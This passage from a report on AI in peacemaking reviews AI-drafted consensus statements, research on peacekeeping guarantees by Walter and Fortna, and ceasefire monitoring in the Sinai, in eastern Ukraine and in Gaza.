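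A GPT-4 model then merged the chosen answers into a few statements, keeping the participants' wording where it could. Native speakers corrected the statements, and reviewers from both sides approved them. Finally, the participants voted on every statement, with no AI predicting or summarising their votes. They could therefore reject a statement that the model had distorted, but could not restore an idea that it had left out.

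In every group, at least 90% of participants supported each of the five statements addressed to world leaders, and at least 84% supported each of the five addressed to people in the region. The team had not set these percentages as thresholds in advance.

| Statement | Addressed to | Lowest agreement in any group |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | World leaders | 92% |
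| An international fund to prepare a comprehensive solution | World leaders | 93% |
| Recognition of both sides' trauma | World leaders | 90% |
| Self-determination for both peoples | Residents | 96% |
| An end to occupation and settlement expansion | Residents | 84% |

The participants also ranked the statements. A statement earned one point for each first-place ranking, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. The ceasefire demand averaged 0.88 points, and no other demand to world leaders got more than 0.33. The Alliance put the five demands into a joint letter for its advocacy work.

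The peacebuilders had already chosen to work with the other side, so their agreement does not show that most Israelis or Palestinians would agree. The project also had no comparison group, and human facilitators might have found the same common ground, though more slowly. Konya and colleagues estimate that the model took hours to do drafting that can take months.

They also acknowledge that ranking by agreement favours bland statements. Everyone can support a fund for a comprehensive solution if the solution is left undefined. The more concrete demand to end the occupation had the lowest support of the ten statements, though the equally concrete call for a ceasefire did well. A peace agreement would have to draw borders and decide who controls the police, and no statement in the project was nearly that specific.

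### The Habermas Machine

Konya and colleagues used a model to condense what people had already said, whereas the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, writes new compromises. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the draft with the best predicted rankings across the group. Members then criticise the leading statement, the system writes revised versions, and the members vote again.

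In the original British experiments, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. The mediators were other members of the public, not professionals. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups were less divided afterwards, and that revised statements won more approval than first drafts. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revisions gave the minority somewhat more than a proportional share.

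Giving a minority extra weight might suit a peace process, where a small community often fears permanent domination. But someone has to decide how much extra weight is fair, and the Habermas Machine's training determined that amount. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critics' objections to such hidden choices. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the goal and the way of combining opinions all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not want discussion steered towards consensus.

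*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the members of a group also never speak to each other. This saves time and avoids quarrels over a policy question, but after a war it may leave out the most valuable part of a dialogue. Wählisch and Kufus argue that peace dialogues are often less about reaching a conclusion than about building trust and acknowledging past harm, which automation cannot speed up. An enemy's admission of a massacre, for example, would mean little if a language model had written it.

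Later designs involve people even less directly. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can read thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It therefore gives each person an AI representative that deliberates on their behalf. A farmer with an hour of electricity a day would then be represented throughout a long negotiation, but he would not have argued over the resulting compromise himself and may not recognise it as his own. ICIP's *Peace in the Digital Age*, the introduction to a magazine issue on technology and peacebuilding, objects that replacing participants in this way erodes the listening that deliberation depends on.

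### Would people accept an agreement that an AI drafted?

People can like a statement and still object to how it was made. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) told a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany about public discussions facilitated by either AI or humans. Those who read about AI facilitation were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion. The effect was weaker among people who thought AI benefits society.

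People seem more likely to see AI-assisted political decisions as legitimate when humans keep the final say. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, asked people to judge different ways of setting the EU's budget. Respondents tended to see decisions by an AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the procedure and its results about as highly when elected politicians decided with an AI as when politicians decided alone, but thought citizens had more of a say when politicians decided alone.

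In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that people could understand. Doubts about the AI judge's accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than the feeling that it had not listened.

These experiments used imagined cases in countries at peace, and nobody had to share a government with a former enemy afterwards. War could change the comparison in either direction. Many Colombians disliked a policy once they connected it with the FARC, and they might have liked the same policy better if an AI had proposed it. They might also have suspected that the FARC had chosen the AI. Researchers could test this by showing people in a divided country identical terms, attributed variously to their own side, the enemy, the UN or an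 AI.

Human approval also gives people a false sense of security if the approvers only skim what they sign. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru warned in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024) that people trust automated systems too much and make consequential decisions based on them. A tired delegation is unlikely to check a model's summary of 10,000 comments against the originals.

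### Being heard without being harmed

The argument for these tools is that peace talks usually involve too few people. Luqman complained that the Yemeni process was designed to produce a deal between two parties and that excluding others made the conflict worse. In a country where travel means crossing front lines, a phone may be the only way to consult both a teacher in one city and a farmer in another. Kufus adds that people of lower status often censor themselves in meetings, and that a private chat spares them the pressure of speaking in front of others.

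Critics reply that leaders can hold a dialogue to look inclusive and then ignore it. Wählisch and Kufus warn that participants will lose interest if nothing follows. Negotiators could guard against this by promising beforehand to respond publicly to each of the main findings and give reasons where they disagree.

Participants also need a way to challenge the summary, because it depends on which questions the mediator asks, which results the mediator publishes, and which comments the model groups as the same idea. Konya and colleagues published only selected results, partly to stop others from using the disagreements to inflame the conflict. That was sensible, but outsiders cannot tell how much the groups disagreed. A settlement that fixes who holds power for decades would need more openness than a joint letter does.

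Altiok, a researcher at the University of Notre Dame, interviewed participants in the UN's Libyan and Yemeni dialogues for *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking*. His preliminary findings were that the tools worsened the effects of unequal internet access, raised new privacy concerns and violated the principle of doing no harm. The published abstract does not give the number of interviewees or describe any specific harm, so the criticism is hard to weigh against the praise from the two Yemenis whom the UN chose to quote.

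People who speak out do face real danger, though. During the Libyan talks, fake Facebook pages shamed and threatened the women delegates, and one of the 17 withdrew. Their names were public, while people in the digital dialogues were anonymous, but anonymity is easily lost. CMI's Yemeni chatbot recorded no names but asked for gender, age, location and party. With 150 people across 17 governorates and seven political groups, each combination of governorate and group had, on average, little more than one participant. Anyone who obtained the raw data could have identified many of them, and the parties already knew whom they had nominated. An organiser who asked for region or party, but not both, would learn less about the country's divisions but put fewer people at risk.

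## Peacekeepers after civil wars: what makes a guarantee hold

Even a settlement that the public supports can collapse while the fighters are giving up their weapons. In *Committing to Peace* (2002), the political scientist Barbara Walter examined every negotiation to end a civil war between 1940 and 1992. The parties signed a deal in 62% of them, but never carried out almost half of those deals. An AI system that only helped enemies sign a deal would leave the problem of carrying it out unsolved.

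### Why disarming is dangerous

*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) traces the problem to a difference between civil wars and wars between states. Two states that make peace can both keep their armies, so if one cheats, the other can defend itself about as well as before. The sides in a civil war have to share one country and one army, so each must give up the troops and territory that protect it. This leaves each side unable to punish or survive a betrayal by the other.

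This is a commitment problem in which the peace agreement itself causes the shift in power. Disarming in small, matched steps does not remove the danger, because eventually one more step will leave a side defenceless, and its enemy can wait for that moment. Walter adds that a plan with a 95% chance of going safely may still be unacceptable to people who could die in the other 5%. New courts and police offer little reassurance at first, because officials from the old warring sides run them.

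The deal negotiated in 1979 to end white rule in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, required the guerrillas to gather at known assembly points, where Rhodesian forces could have attacked them. Two years earlier, their leader Robert Mugabe had said he would rather control the army and let the white prime minister have every seat in Parliament than the reverse. The guerrillas signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers, who would stay until a new government was in place. Mugabe later called the soldiers' presence at the assembly points "the really vital element".

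Britain was not neutral. Both sides thought it favoured the white Rhodesians, and Walter believes this made the white minority feel safer about handing over power. Most guarantors in the cases she studied had some bias, which did not seem to make them less effective. Colonial ties or an alliance can even help by giving a guarantor a stake in the result.

### Forty-one civil wars

Walter tested her argument on the 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She counted a settlement as successful if it stopped the war for at least five years. A guarantee could be anything from a public promise of intervention to a force of more than 10,000 soldiers.

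| Civil wars, 1940–90 | Number | Lasting settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations and an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |
| Negotiations, no guarantee | 11 | 2 |
| No negotiations | 24 | 0 |

The two exceptions were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. In both, the parties had fought mainly through peasant bands or tribal forces whose loyalty they could buy, so they had no organised armies to disband. Mediation was only weakly related to success, and half of the lasting settlements had no mediator. Walter concludes that skilled diplomats often get credit for what their governments achieved by offering a guarantee.

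Guarantors might choose wars that are already about to end. Walter checked this by looking at cases where the parties had already settled their political differences. In Uganda in 1985, the parties agreed on a joint army and a division of power, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force, and the parties never carried out the agreement.

The perfect record of guaranteed settlements is less impressive than it looks. In Chad in 1979, three African states promised a force that did not arrive on time, and the war resumed. Walter counts Chad as a war without a guarantee. This makes sense if a guarantee means soldiers who arrive, but the parties had to decide whether to trust the promise before they knew whether the soldiers would come. The five-year test is also lenient. Sudan's 1972 settlement passed it and collapsed in 1983. Walter counts Lebanon's civil war as settled in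 1976, but historians usually date it from 1975 to 1990.

### Rwanda and Mozambique

In August 1993, Rwanda's Hutu-led government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel army, agreed in Arusha, Tanzania, to share power and merge their forces. The UN sent about 2,500 lightly armed peacekeepers under a Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire. In January 1994 an informant told Dallaire that militias were hiding weapons and registering Tutsi in the capital, apparently in order to kill them. The informant said the militias also planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw. Dallaire wanted to seize the weapons, but UN headquarters forbade it.

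On 6 April someone shot down the president's plane. Extremists began killing Tutsi and moderate Hutu, and the next day Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium pulled out its troops, and on 21 April the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. The killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days. The Council approved a larger force in May, but most of it arrived after the rebels had won the war and ended the genocide.

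Mozambique's government and the Renamo rebels signed a peace agreement in Rome in October 1992. That same month, Angola went back to war after holding an election before its two sides had fully disarmed. Only a small UN mission had been there to watch them. The UN therefore sent more than 6,000 soldiers to Mozambique, and the election took place a year late, after most fighters had left their armies. Donors funded two years of payments to former soldiers and gave Renamo about $17 million to help it become a political party. Renamo's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, announced a boycott just before the vote in October 1994 but changed his mind under foreign pressure. He lost and accepted the result. Renamo fighters took up arms again in 2013, on a much smaller scale.

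Neither UN force could have defeated the armies around it. The force in Mozambique was more than twice as large as the one in Rwanda, but Mozambique is about thirty times the size of Rwanda, so troop numbers alone cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Renamo could gain money and a political future from peace, whereas Rwanda's extremists expected to lose their power. The UN also kept up its effort in Mozambique when the peace process fell behind schedule. Two cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most. Dallaire had a warning three months before the killing in Rwanda began, so a warning alone is not enough.

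### The condition a guarantor must meet

Walter argues that a guarantee works when breaking an agreement no longer pays better than keeping it. Let *G* be what a side gains by cheating, *d* the chance that someone detects it and *F* the penalty that follows. Cheating does not pay if

*d* × *F* > *G*.

In the five-period example, *G* for side A is 3.1 − 1.6 = 1.5. If A has a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty must be more than 3.

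This assumes that the guarantor always acts on what it learns. If it acts only half the time, the penalty must exceed 1.5 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 6. The prize over the remaining four periods is worth only 4, so taking away everything A had won would not be enough. Perfect detection would lower the required penalty to 3, but detection will not help if the guarantor is certain not to act. By April 1994, Rwanda's extremists had good reason to think that the UN would not act.

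Walter's requirements for a credible guarantor are mostly about that willingness to act. The guarantor needs its own interest in upholding the deal, enough force to punish either side, and a way to show its resolve, such as stationing soldiers where an attacker would have to fight them. Such soldiers are called a "trip wire" because an attack on them is likely to bring in the country that sent them. In Rwanda, the killing of Belgian soldiers instead led Belgium to withdraw, because it had too little at stake to fight on. The informant had said that the militias intended this.

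A guarantor can also reduce *G* by making an attack less likely to succeed. If peacekeepers lowered A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6, fighting would be worth 4 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 2.3 to A, and the gain from breaking the deal would fall from 1.5 to 0.7. At a 50% chance of detection, a penalty above 1.4 would then be enough to deter A.

### Do peacekeepers keep the peace?

Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, tracked 115 periods of peace that followed civil wars after 1944, each until war resumed or 1999 ended. War resumed in 42% of cases without peacekeepers and 39% of cases with them, which suggests that peacekeepers make almost no difference.

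Peacekeepers tend to go where peace is hardest to keep. War is less likely to return when one side has won outright, and outsiders sent peacekeepers after only 11% of such wars, compared with 78% of wars that ended in an informal truce. Fortna therefore adjusted for how each war ended, its death toll and length, the country's wealth and several other factors. With these adjustments, peacekeepers reduced the risk of renewed war by 68% after 1989. When she also credited missions with peace that lasted after they left, the reduction was 84%.

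These estimates are uncertain because the analysis of the years after 1989 covers only 51 periods of peace. Given Fortna's standard error, the 68% reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 89%. Over the whole period since the Second World War, the estimated reduction was 32%, which could be due to chance.

| Mission after 1989 | Cases | War resumed | Adjusted risk compared with no mission |
|---|---|---|---|
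| None | 21 | 9 | – |
| Unarmed observers | 7 | 1 | 81% lower |
| Traditional: lightly armed troops | 8 | 3 | 86% lower |
| Multidimensional: troops plus election, police and human rights staff | 7 | 2 | 53% lower |
| Enforcement: may impose peace by force | 12 | 5 | 43% lower |

The groups are too small to rank the types of mission, but the result for observers is hard to reconcile with Walter's 1997 claim that unarmed peacekeepers would do little good. Consent may explain part of the result, because the first three types of mission need the warring parties' agreement, and parties that agree to let observers in may be more serious about peace. Fortna could adjust for a war's death toll but not for how sincerely its leaders wanted to stop fighting.

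Other researchers have questioned whether such adjustments work. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis found in 2000 that multidimensional missions helped but traditional ones did not. Amitabh Dubey applied different methods to their data and found that peacekeeping had no significant effect on how long peace lasted. Gary King and Langche Zeng argued in *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007) that, in Doyle and Sambanis's data, wars with UN missions differed so much from wars without them that the answer depended on the statistical model's assumptions. In *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?* (2008), Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti compared only similar wars and found that UN missions made peace last longer after a war but did not shorten wars still going on.

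During a war, the number of troops seems to matter. Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon studied African civil wars month by month from 1992 to 2011. *Effectiveness of Peacekeeping Operations* (Di Salvatore and Ruggeri, 2017) reports their finding that larger numbers of UN troops reduced battle deaths, while larger numbers of police and observers did not. This is compatible with Fortna's result, since observers may help preserve a ceasefire even if they cannot stop a battle. Matthew Kocher published a critical re-analysis of the team's earlier study of violence against civilians, and the team published a reply.

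A natural experiment by Allison Carnegie and Christopher Mikulaschek avoids some of these problems. The presidency of the UN Security Council passes to a different member each month in alphabetical order, so its timing doesn't depend on how any war is going. As Ratner explains in *Peacekeeping Work*, the Council sends more peacekeepers to a region when a country from that region holds the presidency. Each 100 extra peacekeepers prevented about 17 civilian casualties a month. A similar comparison, based on which countries had Council seats, gave a figure of 12. One weakness is that a country holding the presidency may also give its region more diplomatic attention, which could itself save lives.

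Peacekeepers reduced the casualties that rebels caused but had almost no effect on killings by governments. Ratner attributes this to a mission's need for the host government's permission to stay. Consent makes a mission easier to run but limits whom it can restrain. An AI monitor that needed a government's permission to operate would face the same constraint.

In *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations* (2019), Håvard Hegre, Hultman and Håvard Nygård used statistical estimates to simulate different peacekeeping policies for 2001 to 2013. They calculated that spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates would have reduced major armed conflict by up to two-thirds and saved about 150,000 lives, compared with having no missions. That is about $15 billion a year, or three times the UN's current peacekeeping budget. The simulation assumes the estimated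 effects are causal, so it does not resolve the objections about selection.

Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed this research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and concluded that scholars should move on from asking whether peacekeeping works to asking how, when and why it does. Walter and Fortna produced some of the main evidence themselves, so they were partly judging their own work. Still, researchers using quite different methods have found benefits, so peacekeeping probably has some effect, though the size of that effect is much less certain.

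### How a weak force can help

Most of these missions could not have beaten the armies they watched, so they must have influenced them in some other way. They did so partly by providing information. Peacekeepers who live near a barracks or an assembly point can warn of an attack. Before the other side retaliates for a shooting, they can also find out whether it was a local quarrel or the start of an offensive.

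The prospect of losing aid can also discourage cheating. Renamo's fighters could not easily replace the pay and party funding that came with peace in Mozambique, so cheating would have cost them money even if peacekeepers had never used force. In the formula, the penalty includes the aid a cheater would lose.

Peacekeepers can also keep armed enemies apart. When Nicaragua's Contra rebels disarmed under a 1989 agreement, they gathered in five zones, and government troops had to stay at least 20 kilometres away. The guarantors sent only 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers, but the agreement made violations easy to recognise. It also set aside zones covering a fifth of the country for the Contras to occupy and police. Walter found that parties who kept more power under a settlement needed less outside protection.

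However, when peacekeepers stop the fighting, the two sides have less reason to compromise. Michael Greig and Paul Diehl found that negotiations were less likely where peacekeepers were present, and less likely to succeed when they took place, though this may partly reflect peacekeepers being sent to harder conflicts. UN troops have been in Cyprus since 1964, and the island is still divided.

### Deals that decay when pressure fades

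Some agreements last only as long as outsiders push for them. According to Di Salvatore and Ruggeri's review, Kyle Beardsley found in 2013 that diplomatic engagement and sanctions only delayed violence, which usually returned within five to ten years, while UN missions made peace less fragile in the long term. In *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011), Beardsley argues that mediators who use threats or rewards can get the parties to accept terms they would otherwise refuse. The parties have less reason to keep to those terms once the mediator's attention moves elsewhere.

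Suppose that, in the five-period example, a guarantor is expected to enforce the 60/40 split for the first four periods and then leave. In the last period, A could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it demands that much and leaves B with 0.3. B's total from peace is then 4 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 2.7, less than the 2.9 it could expect from attacking at the start, so the guarantee does not prevent the war.

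The parties could solve this by giving B an extra 0.2 in the first period. B would then get 2.9 and A 2.1, while war would give them 2.9 and 1.9. Giving B slightly more than 0.2 would make both better off than war. A mediator, human or AI, could help find such terms if it knew when the guarantor would leave. Governments rarely know this, because it depends on future elections and budgets.

A guarantor can also work toward no longer being needed. Walter recommends that it stay until a new government and a new national army exist. Sudan's 1972 settlement had the weakest guarantee in her study, a promise from the Ethiopian emperor, but it gave the south its own regional government and an equal share of the army's southern command. In Lebanon in 1958, 14,000 American troops backed an agreement that did little more than create a coalition cabinet.

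### Fewer peacekeepers in 2026

The UN can now offer less help. In July 2026 the General Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, 10% less than the year before, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus. The commentary argues that late and missing payments from member states are a bigger problem than the size of the budget. The United States is responsible for about 26% of peacekeeping costs but has cut its funding for the UN, according to *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?* from the Council on Foreign Relations. In August the Secretary-General submitted a review of the future of all UN peace operations, which member states had requested to make the operations more flexible.

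The mandate of UNIFIL, the UN force in southern Lebanon, ends on 31 December 2026. ABC News' *UN peacekeepers are preparing to leave southern Lebanon* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the force's 7,500 peacekeepers will begin leaving the next day and that there is no plan for what comes after. Lebanon wanted them to stay, but the Security Council, under pressure from the United States and Israel, voted in 2025 to end the mission.

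Israel calls the force a failure because Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed group, built up its weapons while the peacekeepers were there. The force's commander, Major General Diodato Abagnara, told the Associated Press, "My mandate is not to disarm Hezbollah." The peacekeepers say they helped keep the area calm for 17 years after the 2006 war. Both Israel's claim and theirs may be true, since a mission can prevent small incidents from spreading while each side prepares for a larger war. The force could not stop Hezbollah's missiles or Israel's airstrikes in the two most recent wars.

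Global Issues' *Lebanon* (2026) reports that in November UNIFIL was still observing daily violations by Israeli forces, including airstrikes, shelling and demolitions. Hostilities had fallen significantly after a June agreement between the United States, Lebanon and Israel. The main difficulty in southern Lebanon is therefore penalizing violations rather than detecting them. The peacekeepers can report an airstrike the same day, but they have no means of penalizing the government that ordered it.

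UNIFIL's peacekeepers still do things that a report cannot. About 11,000 people live in villages inside the area that Israel occupies and depend on UNIFIL to escort the convoys that connect them with the rest of Lebanon. When Mohammed Aoun finally began harvesting his olives in November, with an Israeli drone overhead, a UN patrol stopped at the orchard. He told the Associated Press that such patrols make people feel more secure.

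### What software could take over

Software could do much of a peacekeeping mission's information work. An AI system could analyse data from sensors and drones, compare each side's list of fighters with registrations at the assembly points, translate calls to a ceasefire hotline at any hour and find patterns in thousands of incident reports. Walter noticed that parties felt safer when both kept some weapons in plain view than when both had to disarm completely, because each suspected the other of hiding weapons. Checking that visible weapons are still in their depots is repetitive work that suits a machine, though it would not reveal hidden weapons.

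A system could also release money under rules both sides had approved. In a process like Mozambique's, it might pay former fighters each month as long as their side kept its depots closed. But somebody has to supply the money, and a dispute over a missed payment could anger thousands of trained soldiers. People would still have to hear appeals and persuade a leader like Dhlakama not to abandon an election.

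Escorting convoys, standing between armed groups, and training a police force that both communities will accept all require people on the ground. Force is even harder to replace. An AI system with control of weapons could punish violations of a peace agreement without soldiers, but it would raise new questions about who could stop or redirect it.

Software is also cheap, which is a weakness in a guarantor as well as an advantage. A government that sends a thousand soldiers risks their lives and its own reputation, so the warring parties learn much more about how much it cares than they would if it sent a thousand sensors. It is unlikely to go to war over a broken camera, and if it is short of money, it might install a monitoring system mainly so that it can bring its troops home.

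AI may therefore be most useful for making a small force more effective. In the five-period example, raising the chance of detection from 50% to 90% would cut the required penalty from 3 to about 1.7. A weaker guarantor might be able to impose that penalty on A, but it would still be about seventeen times the cost of the war.

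## Monitoring ceasefires with machines, from the Sinai to Ukraine

Machines were helping to monitor ceasefires decades before anyone proposed using AI for it. In the 1970s, American sensors watched two mountain passes in the Sinai between the Egyptian and Israeli armies, and the two countries later made peace. International observers used drones and cameras along the front line in eastern Ukraine from 2014 until Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The observers in Ukraine had much better equipment, so technology can't explain the different outcomes.

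### Sensors at the Sinai passes

Israel captured Egypt's Sinai Peninsula in 1967 and still held most of it after another war in 1973. Egypt wanted it back, but Israel feared a surprise attack if it gave up the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route for tanks across the peninsula. Under the Sinai II agreement of September 1975, Israel would leave the passes, UN troops would patrol a buffer zone, and up to 200 American civilians would run an early-warning system inside it.

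*Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998) describes ground sensors that picked up vibration, sound, magnetic metal or the weight of a passing vehicle and radioed a signal to a watch station. The signals showed only where to look, so operators used telescopes, binoculars and night-vision scopes to find the cause. It was usually harmless, such as one of the 6,000 authorised vehicles that drove through each month, a low-flying aircraft or a grazing camel. The sensors went off about 200 times a day. In almost four years the Americans reported 90 violations, or roughly one for every 3,200 activations.

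Reports of a violation went by teletype to Egypt, Israel and the UN simultaneously, and could arrive within five minutes. The Americans had planned to alert each side's own surveillance station in the buffer zone and have its staff pass the message on. According to the official history *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, both governments insisted on direct lines to their defence ministries. Each government therefore knew what the other had been told and when. The United States shared less from its surveillance flights over the area because American experts first interpreted the photographs and filtered the results.

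A commission of Egyptian and Israeli representatives, chaired by a UN official, met monthly to deal with violations. It settled all 90, none of which showed hostile intent. The system also helped when neither side had broken the rules. Early on, Israeli rifle practice made the Egyptians fear that fighting had resumed, and Egyptian construction blasting made the Israelis fear the same. The Americans quickly told each side what the noise was. The two armies later began announcing their exercises to each other through the mission.

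The Americans attributed 67 of the violations to Israel and two to Egypt, and never identified who committed the other 21, most of which were aircraft flights. These numbers make Israel look far worse than it was, because the area the sensors covered began at the edge of Israel's zone but about five miles from Egypt's. An Israeli patrol that strayed over the line set off the sensors at once, while an Egyptian one could go some distance without doing so. Both governments had the map and could allow for this. If an AI system published only the totals, it would mislead people even though the totals were accurate.

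### Why both sides accepted an American monitor

The United States was not neutral. While negotiating Sinai II, it also settled the details of its military relationship with Israel and gave assurances about Israel's oil supply. But it was also seeking closer ties with Egypt, and paid $13 million for an Egyptian surveillance station to match the Israeli one. The United States had strong ties to both sides and a large stake in keeping them at peace.

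The UN was closer to neutral than the United States, but Israel trusted it less. A UN force had left the Sinai in 1967 when Egypt told it to, and war followed within weeks. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 1977 that Egypt and Israel had confidence only in the United States to operate the warning system. When American officials asked that year about hiring some staff from other countries, both governments refused.

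The Americans had to earn some of this trust. They used identical procedures for both sides, and housed the director's family in Cairo and the deputy's in Jerusalem. On the first day they inspected both surveillance stations, found prohibited weapons at the Israeli one and had them removed. Operators later recalled that both sides had tested whether the system was impartial.

Two of Vannoni's findings weigh against replacing such a mission with software. The Defense Department had advised at the start that far fewer people could run the sensors remotely, but the governments wanted Americans on site, and the auditors concluded that the surveillance mattered less than the American presence. Modern AI models are also much harder to inspect than the mission's sensors. Vannoni argues that it helped to use old, simple sensors because both sides could understand them and had less reason to suspect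 a hidden spying function.

It is hard to say how much the sensors contributed to peace. Vannoni, who worked at an American laboratory's centre for this kind of monitoring, thinks the confidence produced by UN and American monitoring contributed greatly to the Camp David agreement of 1978, which led to the peace treaty. Ensio Siilasvuo, the Finnish general who commanded the UN force, thought the American system added very little security. Both governments had strong political reasons to keep the agreement, and might have kept it with a weaker system.

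### A million and a half violations in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 member states, including Russia and Ukraine, and makes decisions by consensus. It sent unarmed civilian observers to Ukraine in March 2014, before the fighting in the east began. After the Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015, their main job was to monitor a ceasefire between Ukrainian forces and Russian-backed separatists along a front more than 400 kilometres long.

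The yearly totals below come from the mission's data, as reported by the Ukraine Crisis Media Center for 2016 and 2017, the OSCE (2019) for 2018, the OSCE's *Trends and observations* for 2019, and the Kyiv Post for 2020.

| Year | Ceasefire violations recorded | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 320,130 | 875 |
| 2017 | 401,336 | 1,100 |
| 2018 | 312,554 | 856 |
| 2019 | 299,633 | 821 |
| 2020 | 134,767 | 368 |

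The figures depend on what the mission could observe as well as on how much the sides fired, so small changes from year to year mean little. But some changes were too large to come from better or worse observation. After a new truce began on 27 July 2020, the daily average fell from 623 violations to 33, so the two sides could evidently stop most of the shooting when they chose to. But one truce in 2019 lost its effect after four days and another after 40, and by late November 2021 the mission was again recording more than 500 violations a day.

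Machines did much of the observing for the OSCE mission in Ukraine. Patrols did not go out at night, when more than half of the ceasefire violations took place. By 2021, the mission had 27 fixed cameras and about 50 drones, and was testing acoustic sensors (The Global Observatory, *Human or Machine?*, 2021). *Technological Innovation in the OSCE* (Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka, 2020) reports that drones and satellites found about two-thirds of the weapons the mission located in forbidden areas in the third quarter of 2019.

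### Jammed drones and closed roads

The warring parties often obstructed the mission's monitoring. Soldiers and militiamen turned patrols back, sometimes at gunpoint. In 2019 the mission faced more than 1,000 restrictions on its movement, not counting those caused by mines, and about 90% were in areas outside government control. Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* (2021) puts the share at 96% for 2020. After a mine killed a patrol member in 2017, patrols had to stay on paved roads.

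Drones could reach places that patrols could not, so they became targets. The OSCE (2021) counted 147 probable cases of drone signal jamming in the two weeks to 28 November 2021. Over the next two weeks, the OSCE (2021) counted 92 more and reported that gunmen had shot at drones four times in government-controlled areas and seven times in separatist ones. The mission lost three expensive long-range drones to gunfire or jamming between October 2018 and April 2019. At least once, it accused separatists of blinding a camera with a laser.

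In August and October 2018, one of the drones filmed vehicles, including a truck carrying an armoured personnel carrier, crossing the border between Russia and separatist territory on a dirt road with no checkpoint. The footage was politically sensitive because Russia denied any direct part in the war. A side with something to hide has reason to shoot down a drone that could reveal it, so the gaps in a monitor's data are not random.

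Better image analysis would not fill those gaps, and it could make them worse if developers trained a model mostly on footage from places where monitors could move freely. A monitoring system could at least publish a daily map showing which areas it could not observe and who controlled them. An agreement could also make jamming itself a violation. But the Minsk agreements already gave observers freedom of movement, and those who blocked them faced no penalty.

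### Why accurate reports did not stop the fighting

The mission published detailed findings every day, but its mandate did not allow it to say who had broken the ceasefire, even when it knew. Readers could often work this out from the location or the direction of fire. Alexander Hug, the mission's former deputy head, said deciding guilt was not its role. This restraint made it easier for Russia to accept the mission, but it also let both sides keep blaming each other.

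*Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025) finds deeper faults in the agreements themselves, which never defined a ceasefire violation or the line between the forces and set no penalty for breaking the truce. Russian and Ukrainian officers had a joint centre for handling incidents, much like the Sinai commission, but the Russians had left it by 2017. Friedrich and Mackiewicz argue that Russia still wanted control over Ukraine and could escalate the fighting whenever that suited it, and that the mission "inadvertently stabilized a violent status quo". After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, Russia voted against extending the mission's mandate.

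Härtel, Pisarenko and Umland (2021) judge the mission more kindly, concluding that its large and constant presence, better reports and improving technology helped to reduce the fighting between 2014 and 2019. This is compatible with the harsher account, since observers may arrange a local truce so that engineers can repair a water pipe, even if they don't change what either government wants. Such work depends on people, and the Global Observatory found that patrols with civilian specialists were better at talking to residents, which made the mission more widely accepted.

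Friedrich and Mackiewicz recommend backing any future monitors with a strong military force, or with economic sanctions that take effect automatically once violations pass an agreed threshold. Automatic sanctions would remove doubt about whether a guarantor will act, but they would also make a great deal depend on how the monitors count violations.

### New systems for Gaza and Ukraine

AI can take over much of the sorting that people did for the OSCE. Staff in Kyiv watched the camera feeds and cut out clips of violations, sometimes hundreds in a day, while the mission received 50 to 60 patrol reports. A model can search such footage around the clock, or compare two satellite images and mark vehicles that appear only in the later one. It can also help to locate gunfire. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a microphone 3.4 kilometres further from a gun picks up the shot ten seconds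 later, and the delays between several microphones show where the gun is. According to the German peace operations centre ZIF, software that collects online posts is of little use for identifying weapons fire but can track propaganda and hate speech.

The United States has led the monitoring of the ceasefire that Israel and Hamas agreed in Gaza in October 2025. It set up a coordination centre in southern Israel and flew drones over the territory. On 31 October a drone filmed men seizing an aid truck, and US Central Command released the video and called them suspected Hamas operatives. Hamas denied the accusation. The footage is good evidence that the truck was stolen, but Central Command did not explain how its analysts had linked the men to Hamas, whether they had used AI, or how often such identifications are wrong. Hamas also had no reason to trust the United States, which arms Israel,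 and unlike Egypt in 1975, it had no friendly relationship with Washington to protect.
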